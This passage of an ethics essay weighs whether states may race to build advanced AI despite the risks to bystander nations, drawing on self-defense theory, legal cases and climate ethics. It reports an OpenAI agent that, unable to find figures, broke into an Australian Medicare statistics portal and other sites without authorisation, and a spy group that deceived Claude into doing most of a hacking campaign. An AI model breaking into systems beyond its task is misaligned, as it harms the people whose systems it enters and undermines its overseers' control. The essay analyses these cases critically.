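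He may be right that a treaty would collapse. But a state that cites necessity should find out whether its rival would accept one, unless negotiating would itself make it lose the race. A few weeks of talks while development continues would set it back very little.

A state can also try to stay ahead without racing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that democracies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, mainly by tightening controls on chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic would profit from weaker competition, so its forecasts deserve careful checking. But if chip controls can secure the lead, the state doesn't also need to cut corners on safety.

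Better security might protect a country more than speed would. Aschenbrenner thinks China could match the United States by stealing its algorithms, or could steal a finished system. If a laboratory works faster without improving its security, the additional advances it makes can be stolen too.

Amodei's argument about countermeasures requires a country to have AI as powerful as its rival's, which is possible without being first. He answers that second place may not be safe for long, because each generation of AI can help build the next and the leader may pull further ahead. That would justify staying close to the rival, and perhaps ahead of it, but a state would still have to show that it had no safe way to do so.

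To be justified, defense must also have a reasonable chance of working. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that trying to win the race through an allied lead is against America's own security interests, regardless of one's ethics. If the winner probably couldn't control its AI, racing would protect nobody, and the government could not justify the danger to foreigners as necessary for its own people's freedom.

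### Redirecting a danger and creating one

Supporters of racing might say that the danger comes from the rival and that racing only redirects it. Thomson argued in 1985 that a passerby may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, partly because he redirects an existing threat rather than creating a new one. In 2008 she changed her mind, reasoning that someone who would not turn the trolley onto himself may not turn it onto another person. She had already argued in *Self-Defense* that people may not save their own lives by deflecting a threat onto a bystander.

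A state can redirect some dangers from AI. If it protects only its own hospitals against hackers, they may attack hospitals in Lisbon instead. Racing can create a new danger, as a rancher does when he lights a fire to burn the grass between his house and an approaching wildfire. If his fire gets out of control, it may burn a valley that the wildfire would never have reached. Similarly, a rival might threaten to conquer the racing state and leave Peru alone, while a system that escaped from the racing state's laboratory could kill people in both countries.

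Racing comes closer to redirecting an existing danger if the rival would have built an equally dangerous system and now stops because it has lost. But racing then adds little risk, so the state has little harm to justify. To the extent that racing adds risk, it creates a new danger, and McMahan thinks creating a danger is harder to justify than redirecting one.

### Racing as the lesser evil

A bystander nation isn't liable to any harm, so the racing state needs a lesser-evil justification for endangering it. Suppose first that only the racing state's citizens need protection. In the earlier illustration, racing by the United States causes about 8 million expected deaths abroad. If we assume that life under foreign tyranny is half as bad as death, racing would have to lower every American's chance of living under it by about 4.6 percentage points just to prevent as much harm as it caused.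 If the good had to be ten times the harm, the reduction would have to be about 46 points.

Partiality might make racing easier to justify if it let the government count an American's freedom for more than a Peruvian's life. Lazar's view that duties to loved ones can outweigh the duty not to kill strangers gives this some support. Quong also thinks a person may give her own life extra weight, which helps explain why Ana may kill the gunman even if someone has drugged him. But Ana's case doesn't show that the government may harm Peruvians, because they aren't attacking the United States, even innocently.

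Giving extra weight to compatriots also produces odd results when every country does it. Suppose each country may count its own people's interests ten times as heavily as everyone else's. The United States and China could then each be justified in imposing a risk that made the world much worse off, and Peru could be justified in sabotaging both. A lesser-evil justification is supposed to give the victim a reason he could recognize from his own position, and a benefit to someone else's compatriots doesn't give him one.

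Partiality seems more reasonable when a state decides how much to sacrifice to avoid harming bystanders. A government need not let its people be conquered to spare each foreigner a one-in-a-billion risk. But it should still delay an AI system by a month for testing if the delay would only slightly weaken its defenses.

Frowe argues in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (2018) that someone who has a lesser-evil justification for causing harm is usually required to act on it, unless doing so would demand too great a sacrifice from her. If racing were the lesser evil, a state might therefore have to race for the world's sake even when its own citizens had little to gain, and it might have to help a more careful competitor win.

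### Defending the bystanders too

The racing state can reply that it is protecting Peru as well. If a tyranny with superintelligence would rule the whole world, a Peruvian has as much to fear from it as an American does. This reply greatly strengthens the case for racing, because the race would then also protect the people it endangers.

In an earlier example, racing cut the chance that someone would abuse a decisive strategic advantage from 15% to 8%. If such abuse is half as bad as death, this is worth as much to a Peruvian as cutting his risk of death by 3.5 percentage points. For his sake, racing would easily be worth an added catastrophic risk of 0.1 points, but not the 6 points added in one version of the two-team example. The reply therefore depends on how much racing adds to the risk of catastrophe and on whether the rival would extend its rule to Peru.

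Whether racing protects people in bystander nations also depends on how the racing state itself behaves. A Peruvian who objects to being dominated by any state gains nothing if the racing state dominates him rather than its rival doing so. A state that wanted to protect him would therefore have to limit its own power over him.

In June 2026 Amodei proposed a coalition that might partly achieve this. Its members would share chips, defend each other, reject AI-powered repression and keep full authority over their own affairs. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but he also wants to make staying outside less and less attractive. A country that stayed out might lose access to chips while still bearing the risk from the coalition's AI, and the coalition could hardly call everything it did to that country protection.

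People can usually refuse to be defended, especially if the defense is dangerous. International law has a similar rule for states. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state may use force in another's defense only if the other state considers itself under attack and asks for help. Racing is not a use of force, so the rule doesn't apply directly, but the reason for it does. Without the rule, any government could pursue its own aims in the name of countries that wanted no part in them. Japan and Estonia are US allies and could plausibly ask the United States to stay ahead in AI, but Peru has not asked either leading country to race on its behalf.

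### What nuclear testing shows about racing

Governments have used self-defense to justify developing a dangerous technology before. Fear of a German bomb drove the American atomic program, but the program continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. The United States was still at war with Japan, but Japan was not close to having a bomb. This history suggests that a government in an AI race should keep checking whether its reason for racing still holds.

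The scientists also had to decide how large a risk of igniting the atmosphere they could accept. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the physicist Arthur Compton told Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory, that anything above three in a million was too much. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at that limit meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The added risk in the AI illustration is more than 300 times Compton's limit. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

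The calculations put the risk below Compton's limit, and later physics confirmed that the atmosphere could not ignite. But the scientists relied on theory they couldn't fully check. A 1946 report on the problem, a year after the test, still described further work as "highly desirable". Häggström compares this with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company judged that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but called for further research.

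A later test showed how badly good scientists could be wrong. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in March 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, would contribute nothing to the blast. Nielsen is glad the mistake was about the lithium and not about the atmosphere.

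Fallout reached the people of Rongelap and other inhabited atolls, and American ships did not evacuate Rongelap until about two days later. It also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, whose radio operator died that September. According to Nielsen, more than a thousand people suffered serious radiation exposure, and the number of deaths is still disputed.

The United States defended its tests as necessary to keep up with the Soviet Union, which had tested its own thermonuclear device in 1953. But the people of Rongelap threatened nobody, and the United States governed their islands under a United Nations agreement that required it to protect their health. It had moved them away during tests in 1946 and could have done so again, so it did not need to expose them even if it needed to run the test. Marshall Islanders asked the United Nations in 1954 to stop the tests, but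 the United States kept testing in the islands until 1958.

Australia and New Zealand took a similar complaint to court in 1973, when France was testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia. France wanted its own nuclear deterrent and said the fallout was harmless. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases, Australia argued that France had no right to drop radioactive material on Australian territory without consent, however small the dose. A country making this argument against an AI race would not have to prove that anyone had died.

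The International Court of Justice told France to stop causing such fallout while the cases were pending. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and kept testing. In 1974 France announced that it would hold no more atmospheric tests, and the court held by nine votes to six that there was nothing left to rule on. It therefore never decided whether a state may expose bystander nations to fallout for its own defense.

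### Whether threatened countries may resist

If racing endangers people who are not morally liable to be harmed, their governments may have a right to defend them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any project that seeks AI dominance, because such a project threatens them whether its builders keep control of the AI or lose it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would start by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs or make chips fail, then openly attack data centers with cyberweapons, and finally use missiles, though Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

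Sabotaging a state's AI project has been proposed on strategic grounds, but the ethics of self-defense also supports parts of it. A government that cuts corners on safety is responsible for the danger, so on McMahan's view it is liable to some defensive harm. Quong would probably agree if the danger were serious enough, because rushing a system that might kill everyone seems acceptable only if foreigners have no right to be safe. Driving carefully is acceptable without that assumption. Corrupting a training run wastes the racing state's money and time but need not hurt anyone, so it is a mild response to a threat of that size.

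Necessity requires a rival to ask for inspections before it sabotages anything. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would help the rival get those inspections, and that AI inspectors might one day check a data center without revealing its secrets. Wide proportionality limits which targets the rival may attack. An attack on a power plant could stop the data center but also cut power to a hospital. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build large data centers far from cities for this reason, much as nuclear powers put missile silos in remote places.

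The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war, which would endanger bystanders again. A state that bombed a data center would need the same lesser-evil justification as the state that built it. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, arguing that Iraq would use it to make bombs, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Governments were unwilling to let one state decide alone that another country's technology had become too dangerous, and AI projects will often be harder to judge than reactors.

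A state that sabotages its rival while continuing to race has a much weaker claim to be defending anyone else, since it removes the danger its rival poses but keeps the danger it poses itself. The racing state may also believe it has a right to protect its data centers. If its race is unjust, it has no such right, just as the gunman in the market can't claim self-defense when Ana shoots back. If its race is the lesser evil, the answer is less clear. In a similar case, a pilot justifiably bombs an arms factory, knowing that the blast will kill innocent people nearby, and philosophers disagree about whether he may defend himself if those people try to shoot him down to save themselves.

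Most bystander nations couldn't sabotage an American or Chinese data center anyway, but some have safer ways to resist. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the Dutch government could block their sale to any racing state. Countries without such leverage can still protest. When France rejected the court's order in 1973, New Zealand sent a navy frigate to the test area with a cabinet minister on board. The frigate didn't stop that summer's explosions, but it drew worldwide attention to them, and foreign protest probably helped persuade France to move its tests underground.

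## Responsibility when others misuse the AI a racing state has built

Some of the harm from a race would result from decisions made by people outside the government. Suppose a government presses a company to release a model before outside experts have tested it, and criminals use the model to shut down a hospital in Lisbon. The company chose to release the model and the criminals chose to attack, so the government may say that it only failed to protect the patients. If that is right, Miller's view would let it give its own citizens some priority. The answer depends on how much responsibility the government keeps after the company and the criminals have made their choices.

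### When someone else's choice breaks the chain

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré describe a man who throws a lit cigarette into some ferns, which catch fire. If a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns down, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying out and a second man deliberately pours gasoline on them, the second man caused it. Hart and Honoré think that, in both law and ordinary speech, a free and deliberate act by someone who means to exploit a situation breaks the causal chain between the harm and whoever created the situation. People who act under threat or by mistake don't act freely in this sense, but criminals who attack a hospital for ransom do.

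A person may be responsible for giving others an opportunity to do harm. In an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole some jewelry, and the court made the decorator pay. People lock doors to keep thieves out, so the theft didn't excuse his leaving the door unlocked. Under a similar rule in American law, if conduct is careless because someone else might take advantage of it, that person's act doesn't excuse the carelessness.

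Governments too can be liable for harm that other people cause. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), Britain's highest court held that the government could be liable for damage that young offenders did to a yacht after escaping from a work camp while their guards were in bed.

By the same reasoning, the attackers' free choice doesn't excuse a developer that skips a precaution meant to stop them. But a developer isn't responsible for misuse merely because it was foreseeable. A carmaker knows that bank robbers will drive some of its cars, yet nobody thinks the carmaker careless, because it hasn't skipped any sensible precaution.

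### Complicity

A supplier who knows what a customer intends is more to blame than the decorator, who didn't know that a thief was coming. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin count someone as complicit if she voluntarily contributes to another person's wrong and knows, or ought to know, that she is doing so. She doesn't have to want the wrong to happen, and her help doesn't have to make the difference, as long as it could have.

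Lepora and Goodin give a rough formula for how much blame a person bears for contributing to someone else's wrong. They multiply how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for her own act (which includes what she knew), and how much the act contributed. They then add something if she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A racing state doesn't share the purpose of criminals who use its AI to attack hospitals, so its blame is the product of the first three factors and is zero if any of them is zero.

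Lepora and Goodin think that complicity can be justified. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid agencies fed refugees in camps that the killers controlled, knowing that the killers took some of the food. Some agencies left, while others stayed because the refugees needed them. On their account, the agencies that stayed could have been complicit and still right to stay. A racing state might say the same about a model that helps both doctors and criminals. But the agencies accepted complicity for the sake of people in the camps, while a racing state accepts it mainly for its own citizens. Helping someone do wrong also breaches a negative duty, so partiality toward compatriots is a poor excuse for it.

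The table compares four ways in which a racing state's AI might harm people abroad. In the last, nobody misuses the system at all.

| Case | Foreseeability | Developer's control | Contribution to the harm | Available precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system sold abroad and misused | Often high, given the customer's record | High if it runs on the seller's computers | Large if the customer had no good substitute | Checking customers, monitoring use, cutting off access |
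| Open weights that criminals adapt | High in general, but not for any one attack | None after release | Depends on what was already freely available | Removing dangerous abilities and testing before release |
| Weights that a foreign service steals | High for any leading model | None after the theft | Possibly large, though unwilling | Better security |
| An agent that nobody directs to do harm | High for the type of failure | High while it runs | Nearly all of it | Sealed tests, monitoring, prompt warnings |

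### Systems sold abroad

A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and stop it. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its model Claude to spy on about 30 technology companies, banks, government agencies and other organizations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of break-ins. The group had lied to Claude about the operation's purpose, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Over ten days Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

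The spies acted freely, so on Hart and Honoré's view they caused the break-ins. Anthropic could foresee this kind of misuse, since it had reported a less automated hacking operation that summer, though the speed of the change surprised it. Claude did much of the work, but state spies have other tools, and Claude sometimes invented its findings. Anthropic's safeguards and quick response also count in its favor. But the next developer will find it harder to call such a campaign unforeseeable. The case is also awkward for supporters of racing, because an American model helped spies from the country America says it is racing against.

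The US government was further removed from the campaign. Under international law, a private company's conduct normally counts as the state's only if the state directs or controls it. The International Court of Justice applied a strict test of control in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The court held the United States responsible for arming and training the contra rebels, but not for the rebels' own abuses.

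A different rule applies when one state helps another do wrong. The United Nations' International Law Commission completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under Article 16, a state that assists another state's wrongful act is responsible for its assistance if it knows the circumstances of the act and would itself be breaking the law by doing the same thing. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice said in 2007 that Article 16 reflects customary law, which binds all states.

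Suppose State A licenses the sale of a model to State B, which uses it to find members of an ethnic minority and imprison them without trial. If A learns of this and keeps supplying the model, Article 16 may make it responsible. A might still object that it never wanted anyone imprisoned, since under the commission's commentary the helper must intend to facilitate the wrong. The article itself mentions only knowledge, and lawyers disagree about which standard is right. If A only suspects this use and avoids asking, Article 16 probably doesn't apply, though Lepora and Goodin could call A complicit because it ought to have known. The article also doesn't cover help to criminals, so the patients in Lisbon would have no claim under it.

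The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, comes closer to what morality seems to require because it makes governments consider how weapons might be used before exporting them. A government may not approve a weapons export if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Without such knowledge, it must still assess whether the weapons could be used for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, and whether safeguards could reduce the risk. It must refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains.

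Applied to AI, such a rule would make a government examine a foreign customer's record before licensing a sale. It could also require the developer to keep the ability to cut off access, an ability that a seller of tanks doesn't have. The treaty covers only conventional weapons. China has joined it, but the United States signed without ratifying it, and Trump renounced the signature in 2019.

A duty to assess risks works only if the assessment is sound. Under a similar British rule, the Court of Appeal held in 2019 that the government had acted unlawfully by licensing arms exports to Saudi Arabia without assessing whether past air strikes in Yemen had broken the laws of war. The government then made the assessment, concluded that the possible violations were isolated incidents, and resumed licensing a year after the ruling. A racing state would have a similar motive to conclude that its best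 customers were safe to supply.

Export rules also work badly when there is no customer to assess. In October 2026 China proposed a ban on exporting technology that uses AI to create malicious software, and limits on tools that find software flaws automatically, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting. A government can apply such rules to a contract with a foreign company, but it can't check everyone who downloads a public file.

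### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model, and the developer can't take them back. The developer therefore has to take its precautions before release.

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot announced that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained with this material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, while the release version solved 81%. InternetUA reports that Moonshot told Reuters it did not want its open weights to extend the absolute limit of cyber capabilities.

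The comparison with other open models suggests Moonshot kept to this aim. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so criminals looking for the most capable open model could already get something better than K3.1 Pro. The uncut version, however, would have given them something new. The existence of an alternative is a better excuse for Moonshot than it was for the SS officer Franz, because Moonshot took a precaution and had a legitimate reason to release its model.

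Moonshot's aim would also be a sensible rule for every developer, since nobody who followed it would raise the limit. But once one company broke the rule, all the others could release models up to the new limit.

The precaution doesn't seem to have hurt the model's performance much. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a coding test, just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But the model can still do harm. The previous version, K3, had solved only 33.3% of the hacking tasks, so the cuts limited the increase in hacking ability without preventing it. Criminals might also train the model further to restore some of what Moonshot removed, and a developer should expect them to try.

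Moonshot argues that open weights improve security because they let more organizations check their own software. This is a better answer to foreigners than most racing states can give. Washington could cut off a Lisbon hospital's access to Mythos, but neither Washington nor Beijing can remove an open model from the hospital's computers. The hospital still has to find the flaws in its software before attackers do, and many hospitals don't have the staff for that.

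### Stolen weights

A government whose best model is stolen is a victim. People don't usually blame victims for what a thief does next, but they make an exception when the stolen thing is dangerous. A laboratory that kept smallpox in an unlocked refrigerator would share responsibility if a burglar took a vial and caused an outbreak.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 is a similar case. The US National Security Agency had found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool to exploit it, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained and published the tool. Hackers then used the flaw to attack computers in about 150 countries, disrupting around a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss of the tool to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. The United States later charged a North Korean programmer over the attack, but it did not compensate the hospitals.

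The agency didn't choose to help the hackers, so it was not complicit in Lepora and Goodin's sense. Its responsibility was more like the decorator's, though Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack and some hospitals hadn't installed it. A state whose AI model was stolen would have even less excuse for being surprised, since even supporters of racing, such as Aschenbrenner, warn of such thefts.

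Racing may make a government guard its models more closely, but strong security takes time to build and slows engineers down. If a state knows it can't protect a model from the best foreign spies, it should treat theft as a likely result of building the model. It can then justify the project only if the benefits outweigh the harm a thief could do, including harm to countries outside the race.

### An agent that nobody directed

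In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal AI agent to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The agent could not find the figures, so it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models also accessed the websites of three other Australian agencies without permission that month. The models took no records about individual patients.

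Nobody ordered the break-in, so no human choice comes between OpenAI's conduct and the harm. Even if the agent made a choice of its own, for this purpose it is more like the breeze than the man with the gasoline. Hart and Honoré's rule shifts responsibility to people who can answer for what they do, and an AI agent can't pay compensation or go to prison.

Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* reports that OpenAI's agents breached the technology company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had set the task and run a model without the safeguards of its public products. The article also reports that Anthropic then found three intrusions by its own models that it had missed, and that Meta disclosed a similar incident. These failures at other companies suggest that OpenAI could have foreseen the general danger.

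OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach was a separate failing, and it was a human decision. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but OpenAI didn't tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until September 10, and then only by emailing an address for tips from the public. For those four weeks, a foreign government was unaware of a weakness in its system that OpenAI knew about. The email also said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but Stanciuc reports that the model stole some.

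Australia itself caused some of the delay. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard of it.

OpenAI, more than anyone else, answered for the breaches. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologized for the breaches and for its response to them. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized again to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon promised to report breaches immediately and to monitor models more closely during training. OpenAI could have done both before June, though closer monitoring takes time, which is scarce in a race.

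Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable", though he said its direct effects were minor. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes his government's plan for an AI safety regulator and its proposal to make it a crime not to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not directly answer.

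American law is unsettled as well. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) thinks a prosecutor could call it reckless to run a highly capable hacking model with some internet access and its safeguards disabled, but at the time no court had ruled on how the main computer crime law applies to such models.

The legal case against the US government would be even weaker. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* explains that an AI agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that states usually answer only for foreseeable harm. States arguably also have a duty to prevent cross-border harm. If a racing state knows about the Medicare breach and still requires no monitoring, it would struggle to argue that the next breach was unforeseeable.

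### Whether this would condemn every useful technology

OpenAI's *AI in Australia* (2025) compares AI to electricity, and nobody blames a power company when a burglar uses an electric drill. If developers were responsible for every misuse, the makers of phones, cars and kitchen knives would be too. Anthropic makes the related point that the abilities that helped the spies in the espionage campaign also help defenders. Its own investigators used Claude to analyze the evidence.

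This is a good objection to blaming developers just because misuse was foreseeable. But a knife maker can't make its knives safe without making them useless, and a criminal can easily find another knife. Ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that terrorists have used in bombs, is a better comparison for AI. The European Union bars shops from selling concentrated forms to the general public but still lets farmers buy them. This precaution can be justified without condemning fertilizer. Moonshot's cuts suggest that developers can sometimes take a similar precaution with AI, though only in part.

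The objection also confuses a complaint about racing with a complaint about AI. Suppose a company could release a model in March, or in June after software makers had used it to repair the worst flaws. Criminals would use the model to shut down 40 hospitals abroad if it came out in March, but only 5 if it came out in June. A state that pushed for the March release to stay ahead shares responsibility for the 35 additional attacks. A state that waited would still have to justify the other 5 by the model's benefits, as other makers of useful technology do. After a March release, the criminals are fully to blame for all 40 attacks, just as making the decorator pay did not make the thief less guilty.

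Anthropic's argument is strongest when nobody can separate the helpful use from the harmful one, since defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it. In that case, removing the ability altogether would hurt defenders too, but giving them the model first, as in the June release, would not.

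## What climate ethics shows about exporting risk

Cheap energy, like AI, is useful, but producing it can endanger people abroad. When a country burns coal, its own homes and factories get the electricity, but the carbon dioxide spreads through the atmosphere and worsens heat waves, floods and droughts in countries that burned almost no coal. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for more than thirty years about what emitters owe the foreigners they endanger, and much of their work bears on AI.

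### Hazards, necessities and luxuries

In *Exporting Hazards* (1981), the philosopher Henry Shue wrote about companies that moved dangerous work, such as making asbestos products, to poor countries with weaker safety rules. The companies saved money by leaving out protections, and local workers' health suffered as a result. Shue thinks that an overall gain to the country from the new jobs does not excuse inflicting serious physical harm. The jobs also didn't depend on the harm, since the companies could have hired the same workers and installed ventilation.

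A state that skips a month of testing to get ahead in the AI race also benefits by putting foreigners in danger. Its excuse is in one respect weaker than the asbestos company's, because the company at least paid wages to the people it endangered.

Shue's *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993) distinguishes emissions by what people need them for. A poor family may need the rice from a field that emits methane to survive, while a rich family could do without most of the driving that produces carbon dioxide from its second car. If total emissions must be limited, Shue argues, it is unfair to make poor people give up necessities so that rich people can keep luxuries.

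Suppose the world can likewise tolerate only a limited total risk from AI. A state that used up most of that risk in a race for market share would be using it for a luxury. Racing to avoid conquest is closer to a necessity. But Shue's distinction determines whose emissions should fall first, and it doesn't show that people may endanger others without limit to meet their own needs.

John Broome argues in *Climate Matters* (2012) that emitting greenhouse gases is an injustice to the people it harms as well as a cause of bad outcomes. Emitters do serious harm for their own benefit, don't compensate the victims, and could easily emit less. The victims also do much less harm in return, unlike drivers, who all put one another at similar risk.

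If Broome is right, a state that proved its racing was good for the world overall might still be doing an injustice to the people it endangered. Most of his reasons for calling emissions unjust also apply to racing, but two fit less well. Emissions do harm in the ordinary course of events, whereas an AI catastrophe would probably be an accident. And a government afraid of its rival will deny that it could easily slow down.

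### How much harm one emitter does

John Nolt estimated in 2011 how much harm an average American does through a lifetime of emissions. He assumed that climate change would cause two billion people to suffer or die over the next thousand years, and put the American's share of the emissions responsible at one two-billionth. On these figures, the average American's emissions would cause one person to suffer or die.

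Kawall (2011), in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, objects to the last step. He thinks that being responsible for one two-billionth of what happens to two billion people is less bad than being responsible for everything that happens to one. His objection resembles the contractualist view that small complaints don't add up to a large one, and it has the same problem. If every emitter relied on this objection, two billion people would suffer and nobody would have done anything very wrong.

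Broome estimated from World Health Organization figures that the lifetime emissions of someone in a rich country destroy more than six months of healthy life in total. Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, added deaths from heat and cold to a standard economic model of climate change. He found that every 4,434 metric tons of carbon dioxide added in 2020 would cause one death by 2100. According to Columbia University's State of the Planet (2021), 3.5 Americans or 146.2 Nigerians emit this much in their lifetimes. An American's lifetime emissions would therefore cause 0.29 deaths, compared with 0.08 for an average person worldwide.

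These estimates differ partly because they cover different harms and periods. Bressler leaves out floods, hunger, war and everything after 2100, so his figure may be much too low. But his main scenario assumes that the world does little to cut emissions, and his lowest estimate is negative because warming also prevents some deaths from cold.

The United States emits roughly 5 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year. By Bressler's figure, one year of these emissions would cause about 1.1 million deaths by 2100 if every ton did the same harm. In the earlier 1-in-1,000 illustration, an AI race causes 8.3 million expected deaths, about as many as seven or eight years of American emissions. Anyone who thinks 8.3 million expected deaths are enough to condemn the race should be nearly as troubled by the emissions Americans already produce through activities such as heating their homes and driving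 to work.

A common objection is that one emitter makes no difference. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2005 that global warming does not make it wrong to take a gas-guzzling car for a Sunday drive for fun, since the warming will happen with or without the drive. He compared the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood. Broome answers that nobody can know that a given emission is harmless. It might help cause a storm that kills many people, and even a tiny chance of that means the expected harm is not zero.

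If Broome is right, an emitter is more like a racing state than it first appears, because both may do no harm but risk doing a great deal. The objection is also much weaker for a government than for someone taking a Sunday drive. The United States emits about an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, and if it stopped racing, the AI race would lose one of its few major competitors.

### Whether offsetting cancels the risk

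An emitter can pay to reduce the carbon dioxide in the air by as much as she adds. Baras's *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) notes that an average American emits more than 14 tons a year and could offset them for only $210. Baras rejects the conclusion that Americans who pay this can go on as before without guilt, which would follow if offsetting were morally the same as not emitting.

Barry and Cullity (2021) ask in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* when a second action can make up for the risk the first one imposed. They distinguish sequestering, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air, from forestalling, which stops someone else from emitting it. They think sequestering often makes the original emission permissible, but forestalling usually doesn't.

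Suppose you are about to drive a motorboat among swimmers, and I pay you to stay ashore so that I can drive mine. The swimmers are in no more danger than if you had driven yours. But Barry and Cullity think my conduct should be compared with neither of us going out, and by that standard I have endangered them. Berkey (2024), in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, doubts that the distinction is sound. Someone living on a low-lying coast might also doubt it, because the sea rises by the same amount either way.

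A state that says its racing only displaces a rival's equally dangerous program is like the second boater. If Barry and Cullity are right, stopping the rival doesn't cancel the risk the state itself imposes, so the state needs another justification, such as that its own program is safer.

Orri Stefansson raises a different problem, which is that the people helped by an offset may not be the people harmed by the emission. Barry and Cullity reply in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* that changing who gets hurt need not make anyone's prospects worse. In *Another Shake of the Bag*, they give the example of someone shaking the bag before a lottery draw, which probably changes which ball comes out but doesn't worsen anyone's chances.

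Luke Elson similarly sees no injustice in shifting risks from some people to others as long as the total doesn't rise. Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, answers that the total may rise if the offset comes later than the emission. He also thinks it can be reasonable to treat not emitting as the default, so that people who shift risks have to justify it.

A racing state could offset some of the smaller risks it creates. If its models made attacks on hospitals more likely, it could pay for better defenses at the same hospitals before releasing the models, so that patients were no worse off. It has no comparable way to offset a risk of human extinction. Tracking and deflecting asteroids, for example, would protect the same people, but the chance that an asteroid will kill everyone this century is far below 1 in 1,000, so even perfect protection would not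 offset the extinction risk from the race.

### From a smelter to the climate

The law on cross-border harm began with a case much like the border plant. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulfur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted down a valley and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitrators, who in 1941 held Canada responsible for the fumes, although a private company ran the smelter, and ordered controls on its operation. The arbitrators ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. But they required "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury, and nobody could supply that for a disaster that has not happened yet.

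This rule underlies Goodin's examples of pollution that a state may not send across a border, and later cases widened it. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. In 2010, in a dispute over a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the ICJ held that a state must assess in advance any project that may seriously harm a shared resource.

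In July 2025 the ICJ said in a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change that the duty to prevent environmental harm applies to the climate as a whole. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another, like the smelter's fumes.

The court described this as a duty of due diligence. A state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent harm, though it doesn't have to succeed. It has to regulate private companies as well as public bodies and enforce the rules it makes. It must also look for scientific evidence of the danger, assess risky projects in advance, and notify and consult other states where necessary. It can't ignore plausible signs of danger because the science is uncertain. The court expects more care when harm is more likely or more serious, and more from states with greater capabilities.

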